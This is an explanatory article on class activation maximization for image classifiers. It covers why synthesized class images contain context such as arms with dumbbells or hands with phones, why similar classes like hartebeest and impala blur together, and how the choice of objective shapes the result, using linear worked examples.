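# Class activation maximization and the extra objects that appear in its images

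## How class activation maximization makes an image

Class activation maximization uses a trained image classifier to make pictures. It starts from a blank image or random noise and gradually changes the pixels until the classifier gives one chosen class a very high score. Researchers read the finished picture, called a class visualization, as evidence of the visual features that raise that class's score. The picture usually contains some version of the named object, often repeated several times, but it can also contain extras such as an arm attached to a dumbbell, scenery, a similar animal, or several kinds of scene run together. One cannot tell from the picture alone whether these extras come from the training photographs, the classifier's use of context, the exact quantity that the method maximizes, or the constraints that researchers put on the image to make it legible.

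### What a classifier computes

An image classifier is a function that turns pixels into scores. Much of the early work used AlexNet, a 2012 network that takes a colour image 227 pixels high and wide. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is 154,587 numbers, which pass through a stack of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the outputs of earlier units by numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer has one unit per class. Most of this research uses ImageNet, which in its usual version has about 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, so the last layer produces 1,000 numbers, called class scores or logits. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials.

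During training, the backpropagation algorithm computes how much the network's error would change with a small change in each weight, and every weight is then adjusted slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Activation maximization keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the image instead. Backpropagation continues past the first layer to the image, where it computes the rate at which the chosen score would rise if each pixel value rose. These 154,587 rates, one per pixel value, form the gradient, and the pixel values are adjusted in its direction.

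### From hidden units to named classes

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method and gave it its name. Their networks, deep belief nets and stacked denoising autoencoders, had learned to model or reconstruct images without any labels. There were therefore no classes to visualize, only hidden units whose function nobody had specified. The images were small: handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and patches of natural photographs of 12 by 12. For a unit with activation h(x) on an image x, they looked for

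x* = arg max h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

where ‖x‖ is the norm of the image (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) and ρ is the average norm of the images in the dataset. The first layer shows why the condition is there. The activation of a first-layer unit is a weighted sum of pixels, so multiplying a favourable image by two, or by a thousand, keeps raising it, and the problem has an answer only if the norm has a limit. The answer is then a picture of the unit's own weights. Higher layers have no such formula, which is why the search goes by gradient.

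Erhan and colleagues were surprised that most searches for a given unit, run from nine random starts, ended in roughly the same pattern. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer ended in the same pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked before only because digits and tiny patches are simple. An AlexNet input has more than a hundred times as many pixels as a 20-by-20 patch.

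Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the method to ImageNet all the same, to their knowledge for the first time. Supervised training removed one difficulty, because every unit in the last layer of their network belonged to a named class. In place of the fixed norm they used a penalty, and maximized

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the class score of the image I and λ sets how much a high-contrast image costs. If the score were a linear function of the pixels, S(I) = w·I + b, the maximum would lie at I = w/(2λ), again a picture of the weights, and a fainter one for larger λ. A deep network is far from linear, so the search has to climb step by step. They maximized the raw class score and left the softmax probability alone, since the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall, a choice that matters for classes that look alike.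 The pictures contained recognizable pieces such as dog faces, fox ears and cup handles, and Simonyan and colleagues remarked that a single picture could show several different aspects of how a class looks.

### The algorithm step by step

The procedure has kept the same skeleton since then.

1. Pick a starting image. Simonyan and colleagues began with zeros everywhere. Their network received each photograph minus the average training image, so zeros stood for that average, and they added it back at the end. Erhan and colleagues began with random noise.
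2. Run the image forward through the network and read off the class score.
3. Run backpropagation to get the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel value.
4. Update the image. With the squared-norm penalty and a step size η, the rule is I ← I + η(∂S/∂I − 2λI). Collecting terms gives I ← (1 − 2ηλ)I + η ∂S/∂I: each step fades the existing image slightly and then adds a little of the gradient.
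5. Return to step 2 with the new image, until a stopping rule applies.

Erhan and colleagues ran the optimization until the activation hardly increased. Others stop at a target probability or after a fixed number of steps. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used 2,560 steps in *Feature Visualization*, and Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) used 1,000 in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. A fixed count can stop the search before it converges. Olah and colleagues found that their optimization had not converged, since it still seemed to improve as they increased the number of steps exponentially. Gradient ascent also doesn't guarantee the highest possible score. It climbs toward a local maximum, which depends on the starting image and the constraints.

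### Noise that scores as a bell pepper

Without a constraint on the image, this procedure rarely produces a recognizable picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started from the average ImageNet image plus a trace of random noise and followed the gradient of the target class's softmax probability until that probability reached 99.99 per cent. Most of the results were unrecognizable. When they added a penalty of the kind Simonyan and colleagues had used, the images became more recognizable and the probabilities slightly lower. Their later survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), gives an example of an unrecognizable image, a square of coloured static that a version of AlexNet classifies as "bell pepper".

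Such images exist partly because there are so many pixels. Over short distances the class score is almost linear, so tiny changes to all 154,587 values, each in the direction that raises the score, add up to a large increase. The bare objective doesn't reward resemblance to a photograph. Nguyen and colleagues offered a more general explanation in 2014. A classifier learns boundaries between classes, and the region on the "bell pepper" side of all those boundaries may be vastly larger than the part that real photographs of bell peppers occupy. A search that starts from a blank image can go far into that region without coming near a photograph, since the network computes only how probable the class is given the image, not how probable the image is.

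This accounts for unnatural images in general, but nobody has fully explained why they look like fine-grained static. Olah and colleagues point to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions, which add a checkerboard pattern to the gradient as it passes back through them. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues suggest another cause in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015). In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five edge filters for the coarsest detail had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest detail had an average of 5.4. Later layers may compensate by putting larger weights on the fine-detail filters, which would amplify fine detail in the gradient as it passes back to the pixels. They call the idea tentative. On either account, the static comes partly from the path the search takes, so one could reduce it by changing that path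 without changing the classifier.

### Hand-made constraints on the image

An image prior is any constraint or model that pushes the synthesized image towards looking like a natural picture. Early priors were rules that researchers wrote by hand. Yosinski and colleagues give these rules a common form, in which an operation makes the image slightly more regular after each gradient step.

The norm penalty is the oldest of these regularizers. It shrinks all pixel values a little at each step, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. It doesn't specifically reduce static of moderate contrast, and the optimization fails if the penalty is too strong.

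Total variation goes after the static directly. It adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels,

Σ |x(i+1, j) − x(i, j)| + |x(i, j+1) − x(i, j)|

and subtracts a multiple of the sum from the objective. Static differs from pixel to pixel nearly everywhere and so costs a great deal, while a smooth surface with a few outlines costs little. Blurring has a similar effect by simpler means: every few steps the procedure replaces the image with a slightly blurred copy, and detail survives only if the gradient keeps putting it back. In the setting that Yosinski and colleagues liked best, the blur came every fourth step, together with a very weak norm penalty. Both methods have the same drawback, which Olah and colleagues point out: they suppress genuine edges along with the noise. Some researchers therefore use a filter that smooths surfaces and spares edges, or blur the gradient in place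 of the image.

With random transformations, the procedure shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each step, so the score has to stay high on average across these versions. A pattern of static that depends on exact alignment with the network's grid loses its effect when it moves by a pixel or two, whereas an eye or a wing is still recognisable. Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent either way, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. They also changed the coordinates of the search, adjusting the strengths of the waves that make up the image (its Fourier components) and weighting all frequencies equally. This change doesn't move the maxima, but it affects which of them the search reaches, and it seemed to reduce the fine static even without other constraints.

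The gradient is almost never exactly zero, so even pixels far from the main object drift into patterns that slightly raise the score. To remove these patterns, Yosinski and colleagues also set pixels to zero if they had the smallest values or the smallest estimated contribution to the activation. They tried 300 random combinations of their constraints and kept four. For the class "gorilla", with the same classifier, some of the four gave dense pictures and others gave sparse outlines of the important regions. The amount of background in a class visualization therefore depends partly on the settings.

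A blur or a norm penalty contains no information about background objects such as arms or trees. If a recognizable tree appears in an image made under these constraints alone, its shape must have come through the classifier's gradient. This cannot be assumed when the image comes from a learned generator, which may supply shapes it learned from other images. Hand-made constraints also don't determine the large-scale arrangement of the image. In the 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues show bell-pepper images with several shiny green segments scattered about and no whole pepper, and they ask whether the network had learned the whole vegetable or only its distinctive parts. We can't tell from the images, because adding another segment is also the easiest way for a pixel-by-pixel search to raise the class score.

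### Class activation mapping and top-scoring photographs

Class activation maximization is easily confused with class activation mapping, a different method that marks the regions of an existing photograph that count towards a class. Each layer of a convolutional network applies small filters across the whole image, and the last such layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where some feature is present. Class activation mapping multiplies each grid by a weight for the class, adds the grids together and overlays the sum on the photograph as a heat map. Grad-CAM, its best-known variant, obtains the weights by averaging the gradient of the class score over each grid. The method does not change the photograph, and the map can mark only what the photograph contains. Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them as a sequence, have no single counterpart to those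 grids. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) catalogues the internal quantities that different papers use instead.

Grad-CAM and class visualization both use the gradient of a class score, though the original class activation mapping needs no gradient and takes its weights from the network's last layer. Simonyan and colleagues introduced both class visualization and a gradient-based heat-map method in the same paper, which has probably added to the confusion between heat maps and synthesized images. Their heat-map method computes the gradient once, at a given photograph, while class visualization starts from a blank image and follows the gradient for many steps.

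A more natural alternative is to run the classifier on a large collection of photographs and look at the ones that score highest. These photographs are real and varied, and making them takes no tuning, but they are hard to interpret. Erhan and colleagues already asked how many photographs one should keep, how to work out what they have in common, and which part of each was responsible. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues gives the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch. If it activates a unit strongly, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. The collection may also lack an image that would reveal what a unit responds to. Yosinski and colleagues describe a unit in AlexNet's fifth layer whose top nine training images suggested that it detected dog faces. The unit also responded to flowers on a blanket in a live camera picture, and the optimized images partly showed flowers,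 though none of the nine photographs contained any. For transformers, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that whole top-scoring photographs are often uninformative for features in early layers, because such a feature may respond to a single patch.

Olah and colleagues argue that synthesizing an image by optimization separates what causes a response from what merely accompanies the cause. A branch can appear in a high-scoring photograph without contributing to the score, while a search that starts from noise should produce branch-like pixels only if they raise the score. That seems right, but pixels can raise the score without belonging to the object. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, give the example of grass. A unit that detects part of an animal's face may also respond to grass, because the animals in the training photographs stand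 on it, and plain maximization does nothing to keep the grass out. Grass would then be a contextual object, something that tends to appear with the target in photographs. It would also be a spurious feature for an animal class whose score it raises. A further test is needed to determine whether a given extra object has that status in ordinary photographs.

### Present use

Zhu and Cangelosi ran the current form of the algorithm, with Fourier components and random transformations, on three convolutional networks and on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about 86 million parameters. For the classes ladybug, monarch butterfly and pineapple, all four networks produced images with the expected colours and textures. MobileNet, the smallest, tended to repeat the insect many times in one image, and the transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear outlines. These are judgements by eye. Zhu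 and Cangelosi explain them in terms of local filters and global attention, but they did not test those explanations separately.

Görgün and colleagues found that the established methods gave repetitive, hard-to-read patterns on a large vision transformer and on ResNet50, a widely used convolutional network. Their method adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of real reference photographs, instead of maximizing an activation. For a class visualization, the references are random training photographs of the class. The resulting images are much easier to recognize, but the researchers acknowledge that backgrounds from the references can appear in them. For hidden units, they therefore weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit.

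Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, extended the method beyond classifiers to features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images. They kept the usual shifts, rotations, rescalings and smoothing, but the search still collapsed into noise unless it began from an image that the generator had produced with the target feature turned up. One channel that normally reached activations of 3 to 5 rose to 14.3 on an optimized image, which mixed eyes, noses, paws and feathers and matched no single species.

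In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) optimized images to maximize the predicted response of brain regions. The predictions came from a model that estimates brain activity from the internal activations of a 40-layer vision transformer. They avoided learned image generators because a face in the result might then come from the generator. For the region that responds to faces in the human brain, the search produced eyes, noses and jaw outlines from all five random starts. The best colour image had a predicted response of 0.343, compared with 0.080 for a portrait photograph. Bladon and Bent attribute part of the higher response to fine texture the optimizer added over the face.

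## Dumbbells drawn with arms

The best-known extra object in a class visualization is the arm that Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka reported in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog dated 18 June 2015. They wanted to check whether a classifier had learned what matters about an object. A fork, for example, needs a handle and two to four tines, but its size and colour don't matter. They ran activation maximization from random noise and required the result to share some statistics with natural images, such as the correlation between neighbouring pixels. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but also a weightlifter's arms. Mordvintsev and colleagues concluded that the network had not fully separated the dumbbell from its surroundings, and guessed that "maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it."

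The evidence consists of a few images from one network. The post describes the network only as one the team had designed, without naming it or its training set. It also doesn't report how many searches the team ran, whether any produced a dumbbell without an arm, or whether the searches maximized the raw class score or the softmax probability.

The passage claims that the classifier associates arms with dumbbells, and guesses that none of the training photographs may have shown a dumbbell alone. Either could be true without the other. A classifier can give weight to arms even if half the training photographs show a dumbbell on a shop shelf, as long as arms are more common with dumbbells than elsewhere. It can also ignore arms that appear in every dumbbell photograph, if the dumbbell is always enough to identify the class. Checking the claim would require comparing the classifier's scores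 for dumbbells with and without arms, and checking the guess would require counting the photographs that show a dumbbell alone. The post reports neither check. It calls the arms a training mishap that visualization can help to correct, but doesn't describe a retrained network whose images show dumbbells without arms.

Popular Science soon reported the guess as fact. Its article *These Are What the Google Artificial Intelligence’s Dreams Look Like* attributed the "long, stringy arm-things" to the many arms in pictures of dumbbells, and *See The Difference One Year Makes In Artificial Intelligence Research* repeated the explanation in 2016. Their version is more plausible than the original, though, because it requires only that arms appear often in pictures of dumbbells, not always.

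### A hand with the cell phone

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2018) report a similar case in *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World*, using a network that other researchers can examine. They used two versions of activation maximization to make images for five classes from CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet trained on ImageNet. One image for "cell phone" contained a phone and a human hand. They point out that when a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a phone in someone's hand, it is unclear whether the hand affected the decision. They take the synthesized image to resolve this uncertainty, and conclude that the network has learned to detect both objects.

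The image doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because Qin and colleagues made it with a generator network. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced this version of the method. The generator is a separate network trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a code of 4,096 numbers. The search changes the code rather than the pixels, so it can find only images that the generator can produce. If many of the photographs showed phones in hands, the generator may add a hand even when the classifier's gradient points only towards a phone.

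Qin and colleagues do not describe an image of the phone made without the generator, which would have been useful. Their account of the comparison is also inconsistent, because it covers the same five classes in two rows of images but puts lipsticks in the third column of one row and the phone in the third column of the other.

Nguyen and colleagues had drawn the same kind of inference in 2016, more cautiously. If a synthesized lawn mower stands on grass, they write, "we can be more confident" that the classifier has learned to use the grass. *Feature Visualization* uses similar reasoning to argue for optimization. The grass is some evidence, since it is more likely to appear if the classifier gives it weight. But the evidence is weaker the more likely the grass was to appear anyway, and with a generator that could be very likely. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that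 a feature in the picture may come from the image prior, the classifier or both. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* concludes that such images convey less causal understanding than researchers had thought.

### Two classifiers that give the same picture

A small example makes the ambiguity exact. Suppose an image has only two features, x = (d, a), where d is the amount of dumbbell and a the amount of arm, both measured from their average across photographs. The classifier is linear, with weights w = (w_d, w_a) and class score w·x. The method maximizes

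w·x − ½ xᵀS⁻¹x

where S is a two-by-two matrix. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature under the image prior, and its other entries hold their covariance, which is positive if arms tend to accompany dumbbells. Apart from a constant, the subtracted term is the negative logarithm of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) probability distribution, so an image costs more the less probable it is under the prior. The norm penalty λ‖x‖² is the special case in which the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1/(2λ).

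At the maximum the gradient is zero, so w − S⁻¹x = 0, and

x* = Sw.

There is only one maximum, because the penalty curves upward in every direction. Now let each feature have variance 1 and let their correlation under the prior be ρ. Then

x* = (w_d + ρw_a, w_a + ρw_d).

The amount of arm in the picture is w_a + ρw_d. The first term is the classifier's weight on arms, and the second comes from the prior, because arms and dumbbells tend to appear together. We can't tell from the picture alone how much each term contributes.

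Suppose classifier A has weights (3, 1.8) and a prior with no correlation. Its optimum is (3, 1.8). Classifier B has weights (3, 0), so arms have no effect on its score, but its prior has a correlation of 0.6. Its optimum is (3, 0.6 × 3), which is also (3, 1.8).

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (dumbbell, arm) | (3, 1.8) | (3, 0) |
| Correlation in the prior | 0 | 0.6 |
| Synthesized image | (3, 1.8) | (3, 1.8) |
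| Score with the arm | 12.24 | 9 |
| Score after removing the arm | 9 | 9 |
| Penalty with the arm | 6.12 | 4.5 |
| Penalty after removing the arm | 4.5 | 7.03 |

The arm is in A's picture because it adds 3.24 to the score and only 1.62 to the penalty. In B's picture, the arm adds nothing to the score, but it lowers the penalty from 7.03 to 4.5 because a large amount of dumbbell without an arm is improbable under B's prior.

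Even a classifier that treats an arm as evidence against the class can produce the same picture. With a correlation of 0.8, weights of about (4.33, −1.67) also give (3, 1.8). And a picture without an arm doesn't show that arms are irrelevant to the classifier. With a correlation of 0.6 and weights of (3, −1.8), the two contributions to the arm cancel exactly, although this classifier's score depends on arms as strongly as A's does.

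If S were known, one could recover the weights as w = S⁻¹x*. Otherwise one needs another measurement besides the picture, such as removing the arm from a photograph, which lowers A's score and leaves B's unchanged.

### The same formula in brain imaging

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) worked out a closely related problem for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. The classifiers they discuss combine readings from many measurement channels, such as scalp electrodes, to tell two experimental conditions apart. Researchers had often assumed that a channel with a large weight must contain the signal of interest. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which they call a filter, from the activation pattern, which describes how strongly the extracted signal appears in each channel. For a classifier with one output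 and weights w, they prove that the pattern is proportional to Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the data. They add that the weights can be read directly as a pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated.

This supports the step from weights to picture in the dumbbell example, because x* = Sw has the same form. If the image prior has the same covariance as the training photographs, the synthesized image is the classifier's activation pattern, up to scale. It shows what tends to be present when the score is high, which can include an arm even if the classifier's weights on it are zero.

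Haufe and colleagues reach the same result differently. They ask which linear model of the data corresponds to a given filter, rather than maximizing a score, and their Σ comes from the recordings, whereas a researcher chooses S. The two methods agree because, for Gaussian data, Σw also gives the direction of the average input among all inputs with a particular score. For classifier B, a score of 9 means that d is 3, and the average amount of arm in inputs with that much dumbbell is 1.8.

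Their examples also show why the opposite inference, from a large weight to the presence of a signal, is mistaken. In one, the first channel records the signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the disturbance. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, with weights (1, −1), so the channel without signal gets as large a weight as the other. In another, the two conditions differ on average only in the first channel, yet the optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight. This raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the true condition from 0.83, for the first channel alone, to 0.92. So even a confirmed weight on arms would not show that arms are more common in photographs of dumbbells, let alone that they appear in all of them.

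### How co-occurrence becomes weight

Training turns co-occurrence into weight through the classifier's errors. Suppose the last layer receives the two features and learns from softmax probabilities in the usual way. Each training photograph then changes the arm weight of the "dumbbell" class in proportion to

(y − p)a

where y is 1 for a photograph labelled "dumbbell" and 0 for any other, and p is the probability that the classifier currently gives to "dumbbell". At the start p is about 1/1,000 for every photograph. If all 1,000 classes are equally large, the changes over the whole training set add up to something positive whenever arms are more common in dumbbell photographs than in the set as a whole. At this stage co-occurrence is all that counts.

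The weight on the dumbbell itself grows at the same time. The classifier soon gives photographs with a clearly visible dumbbell a probability close to 1, and after that they hardly change the arm weight. Whether the arm weight rises or falls then depends on the photographs that the classifier still gets wrong. It falls when a violinist's arm raises the probability of "dumbbell", and rises when the classifier misses a dumbbell because a hand covers most of it. The arm weight stops changing when the remaining errors are, on average, unrelated to the amount of arm in the photograph. It ends up positive if an arm still helps to predict the label after the classifier has accounted for the visible dumbbell.

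An observation in the 2016 paper on generators fits this order of events. Nguyen and colleagues visualized CaffeNet every 10,000 training steps. The early images for "swimming trunks" showed people against a blue ocean, and they gradually changed to the garment itself at around 300,000 steps. In the two-feature model, with S fixed, the ratio of context to object can change only if the ratio of their weights changes. The generator stayed the same, so the shift presumably came from the classifier. However, this evidence comes from one class in a video, judged by eye.

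Linear discriminant analysis, the method in the second of the brain-imaging examples, gives the condition for a positive weight in closed form. It is the optimal classifier when two classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Let δ_d and δ_a be the amounts by which dumbbell photographs exceed other photographs in dumbbell and arm, and let r be the correlation between the two features within each class. If both variances are 1, then up to a common scale

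w_a = (δ_a − rδ_d) / (1 − r²).

Suppose several training sets all have an excess of 3 for the dumbbell and 1.8 for the arm. If the two features vary independently within each class, training produces the weights (3, 1.8), which are those of classifier A. If their correlation r within each class is 0.6, the excess of arms is exactly what one would predict from the visible dumbbells, and training produces (3, 0), the weights of classifier B. If r is above 0.6, the arm weight is negative. If the prior's covariance also matches the covariance within the classes, the synthesized image is (3, 1.8) in each case, which is the difference between the class averages. The image would then correctly show the association in the photographs, but it would not show whether the classifier relies on that association.

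In practice an arm is likely to get some weight even when it is redundant, because training commonly includes a penalty on large weights, which favours two moderate weights on correlated features over one large weight. In the case with r = 0.6, a penalty equivalent to adding 0.5 to each variance changes the weights from (3, 0) to about (1.81, 0.48). The arm's weight also depends on the other classes. An arm that helps to distinguish a dumbbell from a teapot may do little to distinguish it from a barbell, which is also an ImageNet class.

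The evidence is better for the general form of the 2015 guess, that the training photographs are responsible, than for the specific guess about arms. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that spurious features identified in one ImageNet classifier carried over to the best classifiers of the time, and attributed them mainly to the design of the training set. For example, "fireboat" and "fountain" shared a jet of water as a spurious feature. "Dumbbell" is among the 100 classes in the paper's test set, though its spurious feature may not be an arm.

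*SpurLens* (2025) tested five models that take both images and text on the same 100 classes. For each class it had GPT-4 propose 32 possible cues, and it reports the one that most affected recognition for each model. For "dumbbell" these were a kettlebell, floor tiles, a fitness tracker and, for two of the models, a yoga block, with accuracy gaps of between 6 and 12.7 per cent. None of these cues was an arm, but the fitness tracker had the largest gap, and people wear fitness trackers on the wrist, so many of those pictures may have shown an arm too. These models are also so unlike a 2015 image classifier that the result is weak evidence about the original images.

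### Limits of the linear example

A deep network has no single weight for arms. If its score is a nonlinear function s(x), the condition at the maximum becomes x* = S∇s(x*), so the gradient at the finished image replaces w. The ambiguity between classifier and prior remains, but any conclusion about the gradient applies only near that image. Elsewhere, an arm can affect the score differently. Its effect may be large when a hand hides the handle and zero when the whole dumbbell is in view, or it may depend on whether the arm touches the dumbbell. Haufe and colleagues note that nonlinear models are difficult to interpret for the same reasons, but their formula for converting weights into patterns covers only the linear case.

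The example also treats "arm" as a single number, while the actual search changes pixels or a generator's code. This difference helps explain the 2015 dumbbells, because a constraint that correlates neighbouring pixels, such as a blur, contains no information about arms. If Mordvintsev and colleagues used no stronger constraint, the correlation between dumbbell and arm in their prior was close to zero. Classifier A is then the better model of their network, and its gradient probably did favour arms.

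The same kind of argument can't be made for the cell phone. The generator was trained on photographs, and hands and phones may well be as strongly correlated in its images as arms and dumbbells are in the prior of classifier B. But its distribution isn't Gaussian, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that it doesn't define a probability density over images, so there is no matrix S to invert. Researchers can only change the prior and check whether the hand still appears.

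The gradient can favour arms even when arms don't change how the network labels a photograph. Classifier A gives a dumbbell in plain view a score of 9 without any arm. If no other class scores close to 9, the label is the same whether or not somebody is holding the dumbbell.

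## Impala and hartebeest: classes that look alike

Sometimes a class visualization also matches another class. ImageNet has separate classes for two African antelopes, the hartebeest and the impala. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues warn that an image made to maximize the "hartebeest" score is likely to activate "impala" strongly too, because the two animals look alike. Another class can even score higher than the target, in which case the classifier mislabels the image. The survey gives no scores for the two antelopes.

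The example comes from the 2016 paper on generators. When Nguyen and colleagues looked through their images for all the classes, they had trouble telling many pairs apart, including hartebeest and impala, baboon and macaque, and Indian and African elephant. To find out whether their method was at fault, they compared the synthesized images for four such pairs with the four training photographs that scored highest for each class. The photographs were about as alike as the synthesized images. In both sets, impalas had longer horns and yellower skin than hartebeests, bullfrogs were often darker and rougher than tree frogs, and the two elephants were almost indistinguishable. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the synthesized images closely reflect the training photographs.

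That comparison makes it less likely that the generator alone causes the resemblance, but it doesn't rule out the objective as a cause. Both the selection of photographs and the synthesis used the raw class score. If features shared by all antelopes raise that score, both methods will favour images that show those features strongly.

A clear image also doesn't mean the classifier recognizes the class reliably. In the same paper, the classes with the lowest accuracy had images as recognizable as those of the classes with the highest. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to pairs of very similar classes, such as "tiger" and "tiger cat", or "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are separate classes in ImageNet.

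### Three quantities to maximize

There are three common choices for the quantity that the search maximizes: the raw score s_c of the target class c, its softmax probability p_c, and the logarithm of that probability,

log p_c = s_c − log Σ exp(s_j),

where the sum runs over all classes j. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, compare the gradients. If g_j is the gradient of the score of class j with respect to the image, they are

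- raw class score: g_c
- softmax probability: p_c (g_c − Σ p_j g_j)
- logarithm of the softmax: g_c − Σ p_j g_j

At any given image, the gradients of the probability and of its logarithm point in the same direction. They differ only in length, by the factor p_c. Since the probabilities add up to one, the gradient of the logarithm can also take the form

Σ p_j (g_c − g_j), summed over the other classes.

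Each rival therefore counts in proportion to its current probability, and what it contributes is the difference between the target's gradient and its own.

Suppose an image gives "hartebeest" a score of 20 and "impala" a score of 21, and all other classes are negligible. The probability of "hartebeest" is then 1/(1 + e), or 0.27, although it would be close to 1 if the impala score were also negligible. The gradient of the raw hartebeest score is g_H, which does not depend on the impala score. The gradient of the log-softmax is 0.73 × (g_H − g_I), where g_I is the gradient of the impala score. If a pair of antelope legs would raise both scores equally, their effect cancels out, and only the features that distinguish the two animals change. The gradient of the softmax probability is the log-softmax gradient multiplied by 0.27, or 0.20 × (g_H − g_I).

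The example shows why Simonyan and colleagues maximized the raw score instead of the probability. Raising the hartebeest score from 20 to 22 brings its probability to 0.73, and so does lowering the impala score from 21 to 19. The probability even rises to 0.99 if the hartebeest score drops to 15 while the impala score drops to 10, so an image can gain hartebeest probability while losing evidence for a hartebeest. Simonyan and colleagues also tried maximizing the probability, found the results "not visually prominent", and took this as confirmation of their reasoning. Zhu and Cangelosi gave the same reason for using the raw score in 2025.

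Both complaints are correct, and they concern different uses of the picture. The legs, which the impala also has, belong in a picture of everything that counts towards "hartebeest", but not in one meant to show how the classifier tells the two animals apart.

Maximizing the raw score also involves some competition between classes. In training, each photograph changes the last-layer weights of every class in proportion to the error y − p, as in the dumbbell example. These errors add up to zero over all the classes, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the sum of the classes' weights, and a penalty on large weights shrinks it towards zero. The average of the 1,000 scores is then nearly the same for every image. Maximizing the raw score therefore amounts to maximizing the target's lead over the average class, and antelope legs increase that lead a great deal. The log-softmax instead compares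 the target with the classes currently closest to it.

### The same classifier under different objectives

A small linear classifier shows how much the choice matters. Suppose an image has three features (antelope body, long face and long horns), each measured as a difference from its average. The weights for "hartebeest" are (4, 2, 0) and those for "impala" are (5.25, 0, 2). The other 998 classes score zero on every image. Each search subtracts the same norm penalty, ½‖x‖², from its objective.

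| Quantity maximized | Body, face, horns | Hartebeest score | Impala score | Probability of "hartebeest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw class score | (4, 2, 0) | 20 | 21 | 0.27 |
| Softmax probability | (0.004, 0.002, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Logarithm of the softmax | (1.27, 1.04, −0.31) | 7.2 | 6.1 | 0.48 |
| Hartebeest minus impala | (−1.25, 2, −2) | −1 | −10.6 | 0.0004 |
| Hartebeest minus half of impala | (1.375, 2, −1) | 9.5 | 5.2 | 0.92 |

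Maximizing the raw score produces an image that reproduces the class's weights, as it did for the dumbbell. The hartebeest image is mostly antelope body, and because "impala" gives the body more weight than "hartebeest" does, the image scores higher for "impala" than for "hartebeest".

With the softmax probability, the image stays almost blank. Each class starts with a probability of 1/1,000, which makes the gradient about a thousandth as long as that of the raw score, and the penalty cancels it at once. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in *Plug & Play Generative Networks* that the softmax may have performed poorly because its gradient vanishes when the probability is small, and not because it depends on the other classes. If so, the faint results that Simonyan and colleagues saw don't confirm their explanation. The softmax gradient can still work, as it did in the 2014 searches for unrecognizable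 images, though most of those had no penalty to overcome.

With the logarithm, the long face counts for nearly as much as the body, and the horns are shorter than average. Some of the body remains because it still distinguishes both antelopes from the other 998 classes. The hartebeest is now more probable than the impala, but its probability is only 0.48. A weaker penalty would raise it.

### Why the log-softmax, and whether it works

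The argument for the logarithm comes from treating the picture as a sample from a probability distribution. Suppose we want images that are probable given the label c. By Bayes' rule,

log p(x | c) = log p(x) + log p(c | x) − log p(c).

The first term on the right comes from the image prior, the second comes from the classifier, and the third doesn't depend on the image. A classifier trained with softmax estimates p(c | x) as its softmax probability p_c, so the gradient to follow for the second term is that of log p_c. The gradient of the raw score leaves out the part that depends on the other classes. If the norm penalty is treated as the logarithm of a Gaussian prior, the log-softmax image in the table is the most probable image given the label "hartebeest".

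Nguyen and colleagues didn't strictly follow this derivation. They found that separate weights for the prior and the classifier worked better, and in one version they weighted the classifier's term at 1 and the prior's at 0.00001. This pushes their samples much further towards high classifier confidence than the formula prescribes. The argument is still a reason to include the competing classes, but it doesn't justify any particular balance between classifier and prior.

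Olah and colleagues report in *Feature Visualization* that maximizing raw scores gave better-looking images than maximizing probabilities. They thought the softmax might simply be hard to optimize through, so they also tried the logarithm of the probability. That should fix the problem, but it didn't seem to do better than the plain probability. This counts against the vanishing gradient as the whole explanation, at least for images made with hand-designed constraints.

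Nguyen and colleagues, however, found that the log-softmax worked well with a generator. *DAM* (Tan, 2024) also used it, for classifiers of three-dimensional point clouds, and reports that it significantly improved the results. Its image prior was a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a realistic object step by step. Both findings agree with Olah and colleagues, who note that a strong generative model fixes the problem with probabilities.

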